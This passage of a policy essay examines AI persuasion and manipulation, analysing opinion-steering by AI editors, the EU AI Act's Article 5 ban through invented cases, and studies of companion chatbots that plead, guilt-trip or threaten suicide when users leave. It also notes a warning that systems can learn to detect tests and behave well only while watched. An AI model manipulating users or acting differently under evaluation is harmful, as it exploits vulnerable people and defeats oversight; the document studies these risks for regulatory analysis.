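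Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). He argues that persuasiveness is the easy part, that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view people already hold is harder still. He compares a shift of about ten points to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, but still preferring white wine. A real change of opinion may therefore not change what someone chooses, which is why the example assumes that only 4% change their vote.

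The cost estimates Simon cites support his view. Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated that a campaign using AI would pay $48 to $75 for each voter it persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. AI would therefore save between a quarter and about half of the cost. It would save much more if producing arguments were the main expense. AISI also reports little evidence so far of anyone using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale.

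Simon's objection applies less to a company that runs a popular chatbot, because its users have already started the conversation. If a million people asked it which fitness tracker to buy, steering its answers would produce 20,000 lasting changes, assuming the same 4% effect and that half of the changes last. In the product choices that Sabour and colleagues studied, the hidden-aim assistant raised harmful choices by 26 to 33 percentage points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Even a tenth of that effect would be about 3 percentage points. People also tend to have weaker views on fitness trackers than on political parties, so their existing opinions would protect them less.

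### Finding out what worked

The tram campaign would have trouble telling whether it had worked. If it changed the minds of a thousand people out of a million, support would shift by 0.1 percentage points. If about half of voters support the line, the campaign would need to contact roughly 3.9 million randomly chosen people and compare them with another 3.9 million it hadn't contacted to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect by the usual statistical standard. Because ballots are secret, it would also have to rely on surveys.

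A shop can measure the effect of advertising more easily because it can see who buys. If 1% of people normally buy a product and advertising raises this to 1.1%, comparing about 160,000 people who see the advertising with the same number who don't would be enough to detect the difference. Large advertising platforms can run such comparisons all the time. Kopp describes systems that trace results to individual advertisements and immediately use those results to adjust the next round.

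Chatbots usually learn more slowly than recommender systems, which choose posts or products for people. Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, writes in *Collective Societal Risks* (2026) that recommender systems can adapt almost immediately, while any similar cycle of adaptation takes much longer in language models. In the meantime, an advertising system can still switch between prompts or advertisements without retraining the model.

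Records of which conversations changed someone's mind are scarce and valuable. The AI Security Institute doesn't allow Hackenburg and colleagues to share most of their transcripts, partly because somebody could use them to train more persuasive models. A company can build similar records by tracking which of its conversations with customers end in a purchase. If it then trains a chatbot to increase purchases, the chatbot may learn manipulative tactics that the company never asked for.

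### Small shifts across a whole population

The calculation counts only people whose choice changed, so it leaves out smaller shifts in opinion. These can matter if they all go in the same direction. In a close vote, shifting a million people's opinions slightly could have more effect than converting a few hundred people.

Kommerskollegium calls the possible damage a cumulative collective societal risk. The term covers influence that may be minor, lawful and commercially reasonable in each case, but gradually changes what a population believes or does when repeated across millions of people. One of its examples is a shopping site that learns that urgent offers attract a customer. The site then shows that customer more of them, along with buy-now-pay-later offers, and fewer comparisons of long-term cost. Every offer may be legal, but many customers may come to see borrowing for small purchases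 as normal.

According to the Board, language models give broadly similar answers to everybody, so they may present disputed or uncertain knowledge to a very large audience as if it were settled. This is only partly true of chatbots that remember their users, since they may give two people different answers, but a shared error or slant from training could still affect both.

The Board sees a gap in EU law, which mostly focuses on identifiable injuries, defective products and illegal content. Some rules do depend on scale. For example, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, puts extra duties on those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Board wants regulators to recognise collective risks explicitly and to spell out how the Act's rules on systemic risks apply to influence on behaviour, but it doesn't propose a new law.

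The Board's evidence supports concern better than it supports any particular estimate of harm. The Board says that large field experiments have shown measurable effects of algorithms on behaviour, and cites a 2012 study of social influence and political mobilisation with 61 million people. That study predates today's chatbots. The Board also concedes that researchers dispute how large filter bubbles are, and that systematic measurement of effects on trade is limited.

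Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, studied one way small shifts could spread. They asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 disputed topics while preserving the writer's meaning. A program then scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The models tended to push posts in a consistent direction. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favourable to gun control, abortion and feminism on average, but less favourable to atheism. Nobody had told the models to do this. The researchers suggest that overlapping training data may explain why different models behave alike.

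They then modelled what happens when people read the edited posts and respond with edited posts of their own. In the simplest version, each person's next opinion is

x(t+1) = λ · x(0) + (1 − λ) · (the average opinion the person sees)

and the AI changes each opinion x that people express into

f(x) = m · x + (1 − m) · ν

- x(0) is the person's starting opinion, and x(t+1) is their opinion after the next round.
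- λ is stubbornness, the weight a person gives to their starting opinion.
- m measures how much of the original opinion survives the edit.
- ν is the opinion towards which the AI pulls every post.

The AI behaves mathematically like an extra neighbour who talks to everybody and never changes their mind. If all users are equally stubborn and, overall, influence others as much as others influence them, the long-run shift in average opinion is the average shift from a single round of editing multiplied by

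(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

In an invented example, λ = 0.3, m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8, and the average opinion starts at 0.45, slightly against. One round of edits moves the average expressed opinion by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.45) = 0.035. The multiplier is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9, so the population's average opinion eventually rises by 0.066 to about 0.52, slightly in favour. If λ is 0.1 instead, the multiplier is about 4.7.

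Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on real networks, using the edits they had measured from Gemma. In a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of them editing every post, the long-run shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off effect. This figure depends heavily on stubbornness, the weight λ that people give their own starting opinion. In the simple version above, the multiplier can't exceed (1 − λ)/λ, so reaching 8.9 would require a λ of only about 10%. The simulations used real connections between users but assumed the users' opinions and reactions. Few people run every post through an AI editor, and LinkedIn has discontinued the editing feature that the researchers used as an example.

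Their audit of X comes closer to testing a working product, the "Explain this post" button, for which xAI's model Grok writes background information. The researchers used the published instructions to generate 1,170 claims for 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok's claims supported the post's stance 35% of the time when the post favoured abortion rights and more than half of the time when it opposed them.

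The team traced the difference mainly to one line in the instructions, which asked for truthful insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, the bias was no longer statistically reliable. A person had written the line that caused this bias, perhaps without intending that result, whereas the slant in post editing seems to have come from training. The posts dated from 2016 and covered one topic, and the researchers didn't test whether the explanations changed readers' opinions.

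Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that EU law leaves a "severe accountability gap" for such biases:

- The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their tests, but the researchers find it unclear whether providers have to test if a model nudges users' writing in one direction.
- Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, but the researchers doubt that slanted edits would qualify.
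- The Act's high-risk category covers systems intended to influence elections or voting, and a tool for polishing posts has no such purpose.
- The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to deal with systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. The researchers aren't sure that judges would apply this to biased editing.

The researchers' reading of the Digital Services Act may be too pessimistic. A duty to assess risks is of little use if it begins only after somebody has proved harm, and "civic discourse" is a broad term. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that biased editing causes such harm, so a platform could argue that it has no serious risk to reduce. Outsiders could examine Grok's instructions because xAI had published them. To find out whether the feature changes opinions, they would also need data on who saw which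 explanation and what those people thought afterwards.

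## Intention, effect and harm in the European Union's ban

Most of the EU rules that might apply to slanted answers or edits require companies to document tests or assess risks. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans manipulative systems outright, but only if they meet several conditions at once.

In an invented case, a company sells a companion chatbot for €20 a month and keeps training it on users' ratings and session lengths. Marta subscribes shortly after her brother's death and tells the chatbot about him. When she mentions cancelling, it replies that losing her would hurt it. Nobody at the company wrote or requested this line. The chatbot learned it because users who hear it stay longer. Marta feels guilty and pays for another twelve months.

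The text of the ban, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces in full, contains four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
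4. The distortion causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

In its guidelines, the European Commission adds that there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends treating this link as a fifth condition.

### Products, updates and experiments

The first condition is easy to meet. According to the European Commission, a company places a system on the market when it first supplies the system commercially in the EU, even if customers don't pay or reach it only through the cloud. "Use" covers everything that happens afterwards. Marta's company can't defend itself by showing that the chatbot was harmless at launch and learned the plea later, because the Commission expects companies to monitor and update their systems for as long as people use them.

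If the company that runs the companion rents its model from a larger developer, both have duties. The Commission asks who is best placed to prevent the manipulation. It expects the developer of a general-purpose chatbot to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation that it can reasonably foresee, and to exclude prohibited uses in its contracts. The company that rents the model is responsible for how it uses it.

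Research is exempt until a product reaches the market, so a developer may train a manipulative chatbot in the laboratory to study it. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. If Marta's company tested a new version on some of its paying customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the ban would probably apply to the trial.

### How "effect" entered the text

The second and third conditions seem to conflict. A "purposefully" manipulative technique sounds like one that somebody chose in order to manipulate, and nobody at Marta's company did. Yet a technique can meet the third condition just by having the effect of distorting behaviour. If "purposefully" always required human intention, the reference to effects would add little for manipulative techniques, because it would matter only when a company manipulated people on purpose without aiming to change their behaviour.

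The Commission's original 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques that a system used "in order to" materially distort someone's behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques, following amendments from the European Parliament. Another change extended the ban to unintended effects on behaviour as well as intended ones.

The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023) reproduces a draft that already contains both changes, with "purposefully" and "the effect of" in the same sentence. Parliament endorsed its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, and the negotiators agreed on a compromise that December, according to European Sources Online. The negotiators therefore had months to remove either expression, but kept both. They changed the harm condition slightly, from "likely" to "reasonably likely" harm.

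This history supports a broad reading of the ban, because lawmakers could have kept "in order to" if they had wanted to reach only intentional manipulation. But a company could also use it to argue for a narrower reading, because lawmakers chose to write "purposefully manipulative" rather than just "manipulative".

### Purpose without a person who has it

The European Commission resolves the conflict by reading "purposefully" as describing the technique, so an objective aim is enough. That aim may be the provider's, the deployer's or the system's own, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with implicit objectives. An intention to distort behaviour meets the third condition but isn't required.

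On this reading, the plea Marta heard can be purposeful even though nobody had that purpose. Training kept the line because of its effect on people who are about to leave. This is close to what Carroll and colleagues call an incentive, which also doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind.

Marta's company would struggle to use the exception for incidental results, which also requires appropriate precautions. It chose session length as a training goal, and the plea serves that goal whenever it keeps someone talking. Clean test results would help the company but wouldn't be conclusive, because the Commission warns that a system can learn to recognise when it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. The Commission counts this behaviour as itself a deceptive technique.

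The case is harder if a company tested for emotional blackmail before release and found none, but the habit still turned up in thousands of conversations. Such a regular pattern is hard to call incidental, so the ban would seem to apply despite the precautions. But the Commission also discusses a well-being chatbot that pushes people to exercise without rest or water until some fall seriously ill. The Commission bases that breach partly on the provider's failure to take preventive measures, which suggests that a careful provider might not be in breach. The Commission doesn't reconcile the two passages in its guidelines.

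An authority could avoid the argument about "purposefully" by treating the plea as deceptive. The Commission lists deceptive techniques as a separate category and applies the word "purposefully" only to manipulative ones. A technique is deceptive if it presents false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. A chatbot's claim that it would be hurt is false if, as El-Sayed and colleagues believe, AI systems can't have emotions.

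The company would reply that Marta knew she was talking to a program and had paid for a character that talks as if it had feelings. The Commission agrees that telling people they are dealing with AI reduces the risk of deception. But it doesn't consider this notice a complete defence, since people may know about an attempt to influence them and still be unable to resist it. Marta could know that the chatbot is software and still feel guilty.

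The subliminal category is less likely to apply, because Marta read the sentence and understood it. She didn't know that training had selected it, and the Commission does mention people who are unaware of how an influence works. But that test would again cover nearly every chatbot.

Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what "purposefully" means. The Commission writes that the Act's prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly, because breaches interfere most with other people's freedoms and lead to the highest fines. A company could quote this to the Court and argue that "purposefully", interpreted narrowly, requires a person with a purpose.

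### Whether Marta could still decide for herself

The third condition is appreciable impairment, which the European Commission understands as a substantial reduction in someone's ability to make an informed and autonomous decision. To be informed, people need to know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the system may affect their behaviour. Marta knew the price and how to cancel, but she didn't know that the chatbot's expressions of hurt were a learned reply that keeps customers paying, which was relevant to her decision.

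The Commission borrows its standard of proof from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. An authority only has to prove that a practice was likely to change what a customer did, not that it actually did. The authority normally considers the effect on an average member of the group the system affects, who is reasonably well informed and attentive. If a system tailors its influence to individuals, the authority can consider the effect on a particular person instead.

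The choice between these two perspectives could decide Marta's case. The company might argue that an average adult would ignore a program's complaint about being abandoned. But Marta had told the chatbot about the brother's death, and it used what she said, so an authority would have good reason to ask how the plea affects someone in her position.

Company data could help to show the effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 subscribers mention cancelling and the company lets the chatbot make its plea to a random half of them. Of those who don't hear the plea, 45% cancel, compared with 30% of those who do. The plea has therefore stopped about 750 of the 5,000 people who heard it from cancelling.

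| | Hear no plea | Hear the plea |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Cancel | 2,250 | 1,500 |
| Stay | 2,750 | 3,500 |

These figures are weak evidence that the plea changed Marta's own decision. If the plea drove no one away, about 2,750 of the 3,500 people who heard it and stayed would have stayed anyway, so the chance that it changed any one person's decision is 750 in 3,500, or about 21%. But the Act also covers distortion of a group's behaviour, and the experiment is strong evidence that the plea changes what a group does.

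An authority would also need to show that the plea impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. The experiment shows that people decided differently, but a 50% discount might keep just as many subscribers, and nobody would say that it prevented them from making an informed decision. The authority would therefore need to use the transcripts to explain how the plea influences people, by making them feel responsible for a being that doesn't suffer.

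### Significant harm

A breach depends on significant harm as well as a distorted decision. The European Commission recognises physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. The factors it lists for judging whether harm is significant are how severe and intense it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether it builds up with other effects, and whether it lasts or can be undone.

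Marta's extra year cost her €240, which is unpleasant for most people but hardly significant financial harm unless she was already in serious difficulty. If all 750 people paid for another year, the company earned €180,000 from the plea. Yet the Commission writes that the effects on individuals must always be material and significant, so a large total isn't enough if each person loses little. A company that takes a little money from each of many people may therefore fall outside the ban, which is one reason Kommerskollegium wants regulators to recognise collective risks.

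The ban is more likely to apply when the harm is psychological. The Commission gives the example of a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people dependent on it and encourages behaviour similar to addiction. The possible consequences include suicidal behaviour. The Commission says the ban doesn't cover a human-like companion that makes people more engaged but doesn't use other manipulative practices likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment.

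Marta's companion chatbot falls between these examples. If she loses a few hours of sleep, the harm is brief and reversible. If she stops seeing her friends over the year and becomes depressed, the harm may well be significant. Recital 29, an explanatory passage of the Act available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, expressly includes harm that accumulates over time. This matters for companion chatbots because each evening's conversation may do little damage on its own.

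The harm also has to follow from the distorted behaviour. If Marta had ignored the plea, cancelled and felt guilty for a month, the chatbot would have hurt her without changing her decision. The ban would then apply only if an authority could show that the plea was likely to lead others to make harmful decisions.

### What caused the harm

Marta was grieving before she opened the app, so her depression might have developed without it. The European Commission says the ban doesn't cover harm from outside causes that a company could neither control nor reasonably foresee. For example, it may be unable to foresee depression caused by events in a person's private life that it doesn't know about.

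The exclusion is hard to apply to Marta's company, since she had told the chatbot about her brother and a firm that sells companionship can expect some bereaved customers. But foreseeing that grieving people will subscribe doesn't show that the chatbot made their grief worse. It may even have comforted Marta on some evenings. To separate the plea's effect from that of her loss, an authority would ideally compare bereaved people who heard the plea with similar people who used the same companion without it. The company's experiment counted cancellations and did not measure anyone's mental health.

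The hardest condition to prove is that the technique caused significant harm. An authority can find the technique in transcripts and estimate its effect from subscription records, but harm develops over months, while many other things also influence a person's life. The people who suffer most may also be the least willing to hand over their conversations.

The words "reasonably likely" make the task somewhat easier. An authority needn't wait until Marta falls ill if research on similar products shows that such pleas tend to isolate bereaved people. It still has to show, on accepted scientific grounds, that the harm could reasonably be predicted. The Commission notes that a system's opacity may affect this assessment, but it doesn't explain whether the doubt should count against the company that built the system or against the authority that has to prove its case.

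In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the third condition requires process harm and the fourth requires outcome harm. The ban therefore does not protect someone whose judgement a chatbot has badly impaired if the outcome is good or the harm is modest.

### Gaps that critics see

The Act doesn't define the three kinds of technique or significant harm. The European Commission fills these gaps with descriptions and examples, but says that each case needs its own assessment. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats this in *Prohibited practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum finds the threshold high and some of the criteria highly subjective, such as whether a technique has influenced the way someone forms values and opinions.

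The ban doesn't list forbidden techniques, so a company that wants to obey it can't look up which replies to train away. But its broad wording can cover tactics that a model learns and nobody thought to list. Consumer law has long relied on broad terms such as "misleading" and left courts to refine them. That takes years of decisions, and until then some firms may remove harmless features out of caution, and others may keep harmful ones.

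Another objection concerns output that misleads people without being false. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that regulators define hallucination too narrowly, as factual error. They also count flattery, oversimplification and a false impression of consensus as hallucinations. They say EU instruments such as the AI Act deal poorly with ambiguity and reinforced bias. They also describe an "accuracy paradox", in which greater accuracy can make things worse because people trust a system more than they should and check its output less.

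A loan chatbot could mislead in this way by quoting the correct monthly payment to a worried borrower and never mentioning the total cost. The wording of the ban can cover this. The European Commission includes misleading information alongside false information, and it cites a Court of Justice judgment that even accurate information can mislead through its presentation. The objection is stronger on evidence. An investigator can check an invented fee against a price list, but someone has to decide what a fair answer would have included before calling an omission misleading.

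The broad definition of hallucination that Li and colleagues prefer could also weaken protection for users. The Commission's exception for hallucinations applies particularly if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if the system is neither intended nor used for sensitive areas such as health, education or elections. If flattery counted as hallucination, a company could try to use this exception for learned flattery by adding a warning and a few safeguards, so the narrow definition protects users better for this purpose.

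The harm condition attracts the most serious criticism. As long as no individual suffers significant harm, a company could run Marta's plea for years, knowing from its own experiment that it works, without breaching the ban. But the European Commission points out that consumer protection law has no such threshold, so the plea could still be an unfair commercial practice.

### The defence of a high threshold

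Without the harm condition, the ban would catch many kinds of influence that few people want to outlaw. The European Commission gives several examples of systems that use manipulative techniques or read people's emotions but are unlikely to do significant harm:

- A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. They may feel some discomfort, but the long-term benefit to their health outweighs it.
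- A security course sends people fake phishing messages that exploit their cognitive biases, so that they learn to recognise real ones.
- A music service infers listeners' moods and picks songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones.

The Act's recitals add that ordinary advertising isn't manipulative in itself and that the ban doesn't affect lawful medical treatment. A clinic may use subliminal techniques in psychological treatment if it follows medical standards and the patient or a legal representative has explicitly consented.

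Public health messages show why a wider ban would be hard to apply. Philosophers' tests for manipulation give conflicting results for the health service's bot that frightens a smoker with pictures of diseased lungs. The harm condition lets an authority leave such questions open when nobody is likely to get hurt. Without it, officials would have to judge the emotional tone of anti-smoking campaigns, charity appeals and car advertisements, with a very large fine at stake.

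These examples justify some harm condition, but they don't show that the harm has to be significant. A rule against manipulation that causes any real loss would still permit the phishing course and the music service, and it could cover Marta's €240. Lawmakers could also have exempted therapy by requiring consent, without requiring significant harm in all other cases. The stop-smoking example is also uncomfortable because the Commission doesn't say that the chatbot's users agreed to subliminal techniques, and it excuses the method mainly because the result is good.

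The better argument for the threshold is that the ban is the harshest rule in the Act. An authority that applies it treats a practice as unacceptable in principle, while consumer law is more flexible and can deal with smaller losses through orders, refunds or lower fines. That argument depends on consumer law covering what the ban leaves out. If nobody enforces consumer law against companion chatbots, the high threshold will leave people like Marta unprotected.

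### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €140 million. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, which follows the consolidated text of July 2026, gives the same ceilings.

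The European Commission explains that national market surveillance authorities can act on their own initiative or on a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain, so Marta's sister or a consumer group could complain on her behalf. If a case reaches beyond one country, the authority must inform the Commission and the authorities in other member states. The Commission can then decide whether the system involves a prohibited practice, which should prevent the same chatbot from being illegal in Spain but legal in Portugal.

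The Commission published its guidelines two days after the ban began to apply. It had to illustrate them with hypothetical products and take many of its tests from court judgments about ordinary selling. Lawmakers have since amended the Act again through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the changes include two new prohibitions and new enforcement powers for the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI.

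More enforcers won't make Marta's case much easier unless they can get the right records. Her complaint would probably begin with a few screenshots of a chatbot's messages that it would miss her. To take the case further, an authority would need the results of the cancellation experiment, the goals the company set in training, and whatever its staff wrote when they first noticed the plea worked.

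## Vulnerable users and the rules on companion chatbots

Marta was grieving when the chatbot pleaded with her, but her grief counts only indirectly under the EU's general ban on manipulation. The next provision of the AI Act, Article 5(1)(b), bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". Its conditions on distorted behaviour and significant harm are much like those of the general ban.

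This ban suits learned manipulation better than the general one in one respect, because it doesn't contain the word "purposefully" or require a particular kind of technique. If a companion chatbot learned in training to act hurt because this kept children chatting longer, the effect on the children would be enough, provided the harm was significant. But an authority also has to show that the vulnerability comes from one of the listed causes.

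### A list of groups or a passing state

Paul, an invented example, is 41, healthy and well paid. His divorce became final on Monday. On Thursday at midnight he tells a companion chatbot that his flat is unbearably quiet. When he says he should go to bed, the chatbot replies that it is lonely too and asks him to stay.

Article 5(1)(b) probably doesn't protect Paul. In its guidelines, the European Commission says that a "specific social or economic situation" usually means something lasting, although temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can feel lonely, and leaves such cases to the general ban. If the divorce had left Paul with debts he couldn't pay, the article might protect him from a chatbot that exploited those debts, but not from one that exploited his loneliness.

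A different approach treats vulnerability as a state that people enter and leave. On this view, Paul is vulnerable this week but probably won't be next year. A companion chatbot is well placed to detect this because he tells it what he is going through. Some apps collect such information before the first conversation. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) reports that Replika first gives new users a long survey about their desires and mental health.

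A model can learn to treat Paul differently without anyone at the company labelling him as vulnerable. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to pick out the 2% of users who rewarded manipulation. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the American digital rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) include targeting vulnerable users among the dark patterns they describe. They say they have no evidence of companies doing this, but warn that a system optimised for engagement could end up using people's most intimate disclosures to keep them talking.

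A list of groups is practical because a company knows in advance whom the rule protects and doesn't have to monitor anyone's feelings. But a list can fail to protect even the people on it. Suppose Paul's mother is 78 and recently widowed. If the chatbot exploits her grief, the company can argue that her vulnerability comes from her loss, not her age.

The second approach fits people's lives better, but almost everyone would qualify as vulnerable at some time. A company that had to protect people in a passing state would also have to look for signs of it, and it could use what it found to help them or to exploit them. For example, a system that infers Paul is lonely can suggest that he phone a friend or offer him a discount on an annual subscription.

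Lawmakers could avoid this problem by regulating how chatbots treat all users. A rule against chatbots pleading with users who say goodbye would protect Paul and his mother without classifying them. The case for such a rule depends on how often companion chatbots plead and whether the pleas keep users from leaving.

### What happens when people say goodbye

The most detailed evidence comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots or just close the app. Across three sets of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and it rose above half in some of the longest conversations.

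They then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with each chatbot and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies per app, and two of them judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative:

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
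| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to about 31%. The apps were real, but a language model wrote the users' side of the farewells, which the paper's abstract calls real.

The category of manipulation was also broad. The most common type, about a third of the manipulative replies, made the user feel that they were leaving too soon, as a polite host might. About 21% of the manipulative replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, as Marta's did. That is about 79 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps, or 8%. Joshi and colleagues give the figure as 21% of responses, which could be misread as 21% of all the replies.

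De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such messages work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave each person one of six replies, after which they could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
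| A plea that it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

The table leaves out three other manipulative replies, whose effects fell between those of the plea and the hint. The researchers describe the largest effect as a fourteenfold increase in engagement. The ratio is large, but the neutral goodbye produced almost no messages, and even the most effective reply kept people for less than a minute and a half longer on average. The participants also had not used the chatbot before and had come for a paid study, so half a minute of extra conversation is weak evidence about whether a plea can persuade someone to buy a year's subscription.

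The reasons people stayed are more worrying than how long they stayed. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked by making them more curious, but they were no more likely to think they would enjoy continuing. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it did not require a long relationship. Among 250 people who wrote back after one of the manipulative replies, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. One person, after the chatbot described grabbing them by the arm, suggested talking again after eight that evening.

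These participants were ordinary adults. Their results suggest that a plea could affect Paul even without his divorce, although the divorce may make the effect stronger. The researchers found no sign that guilt kept people talking, but they note that guilt usually needs a closer bond than a single conversation provides. Marta, who had talked to her companion for weeks, might have reacted differently.

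In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies in an imaginary app. The plea about needing the user raised their intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale. The hint had no detectable effect on that intention, even though it had kept people longest. Companies therefore have some commercial reason to avoid the crudest pleas, but market pressure may not discourage them from using the hint.

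### Companions over weeks and months

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were 18 to 25, and 13 of them shared parts of their chat histories. The study is too small to show how common their experiences are, and people with unusual experiences may have been more willing to take part. But it gives a much fuller picture of how pressure can develop than short experiments, which can't show what happens in a long relationship.

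One man told his companion he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began asking what was troubling it. A woman said hers asked every morning whether she really loved it and wouldn't accept her answers. Another woman's companion sent her phone notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend, asking why she wasn't with it instead. When one participant tried to break up with her companion, it threatened to kill itself, and she had since been afraid to try another.

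Other people described help they valued. An autistic man said his companion understood his family problems and was worth $40 to him. The companion had told him that it was autistic too and had had similar trouble with its own family, so the comfort he described depended partly on an invented biography. Another companion told a woman that it might be good for her to go out and talk to people, then added that she would always have it.

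Rauh and colleagues examined five companion apps in November 2025, following the same script in each, from opening an account to cancelling a subscription. Near the end, they told the characters that they would unsubscribe and delete the app. Most characters answered with sadness or asked for an explanation, and one on Nomi begged the user not to go. The researchers sent each character only one such message, so the result shows that these replies occur in normal use but not how often.

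### Who put the plea there

None of these studies establishes why the chatbots plead. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' prompts or side effects of fine-tuning. Flourish made no pleas in 200 replies, so its true rate is probably below about 1.5%, and pleading doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of building a companion. The researchers take this result as a sign that a company's aims influence how its chatbot behaves. That is plausible, but Flourish differs from the others in many ways, and its developers could have avoided pleas through a prompt, a filter or different training data.

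Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 cases in which an app presented its character as human-like, for example by giving it hunger or childhood memories. Of these, 67 were designed into the interface, 84 were in text or other content that the model generated, and 20 could have come from either. This gives a rough idea of how much design and model output each contribute, but the 84 can't all count as learned, because a developer may have used a hidden system prompt to instruct the model to talk about its feelings.

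Users write many of the characters on companion apps, which adds a source of manipulation that other chatbots mostly lack. A user based the companion that threatened suicide on a character in a novel who had a mental illness. That user may have wanted a dramatic story, but the participant knew nothing about the novel and thought she had met a gentleman. The threat could have come from the character description, from the novels and forum posts in the model's training text, or from a reward for long conversations. Whichever explanation is right, the platform chose to offer the character to strangers.

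A designer may also choose a feature without thinking about its effects. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) suggests that human-like cues have become so normal in the industry that designers may not recognise them as an ethical problem. Joshi and colleagues accept that a dark pattern in a chatbot can emerge without deliberate intent, but add that differences between platforms show the influence of design. They drew their 37 patterns from a review of earlier research on websites, games and other technology. They looked for examples in current chatbots but did not count how often each pattern occurs. Some patterns, such as threatening to erase a companion's memories unless the user pays, are only predictions.

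### What the new laws require

Washington State's HB 2225, enacted in 2026 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, comes closest to a rule against pleading. Its definition of a companion chatbot covers systems that give "human-like responses" and can "sustain a relationship over multiple interactions" (Mondaq, *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*). An operator that knows a user is a minor, or directs its chatbot to minors, must take "reasonable measures to prohibit the use of manipulative engagement techniques" (Mayer Brown, 2026). The official text defines these as techniques that cause the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship" with the user (Washington State Legislature, *ESHB 2225*).

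The law's examples include imitating a romantic partner and asking for purchases that supposedly keep the relationship alive, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals. A plea like the one Paul heard also seems to fit the general definition, because it prolongs an emotional relationship.

A company might argue that a plea its model learned isn't a technique, because no person used it. The duty to take measures makes this argument less convincing, since a company could just stop using tactics it had chosen. The bill first introduced in the Washington State Legislature told operators to prohibit the techniques. The later version requires only reasonable measures, which is weaker but suits learned behaviour better. An operator can't promise that a model will never plead with a child, but it can test for pleas, filter them and retrain the model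 when it finds them.

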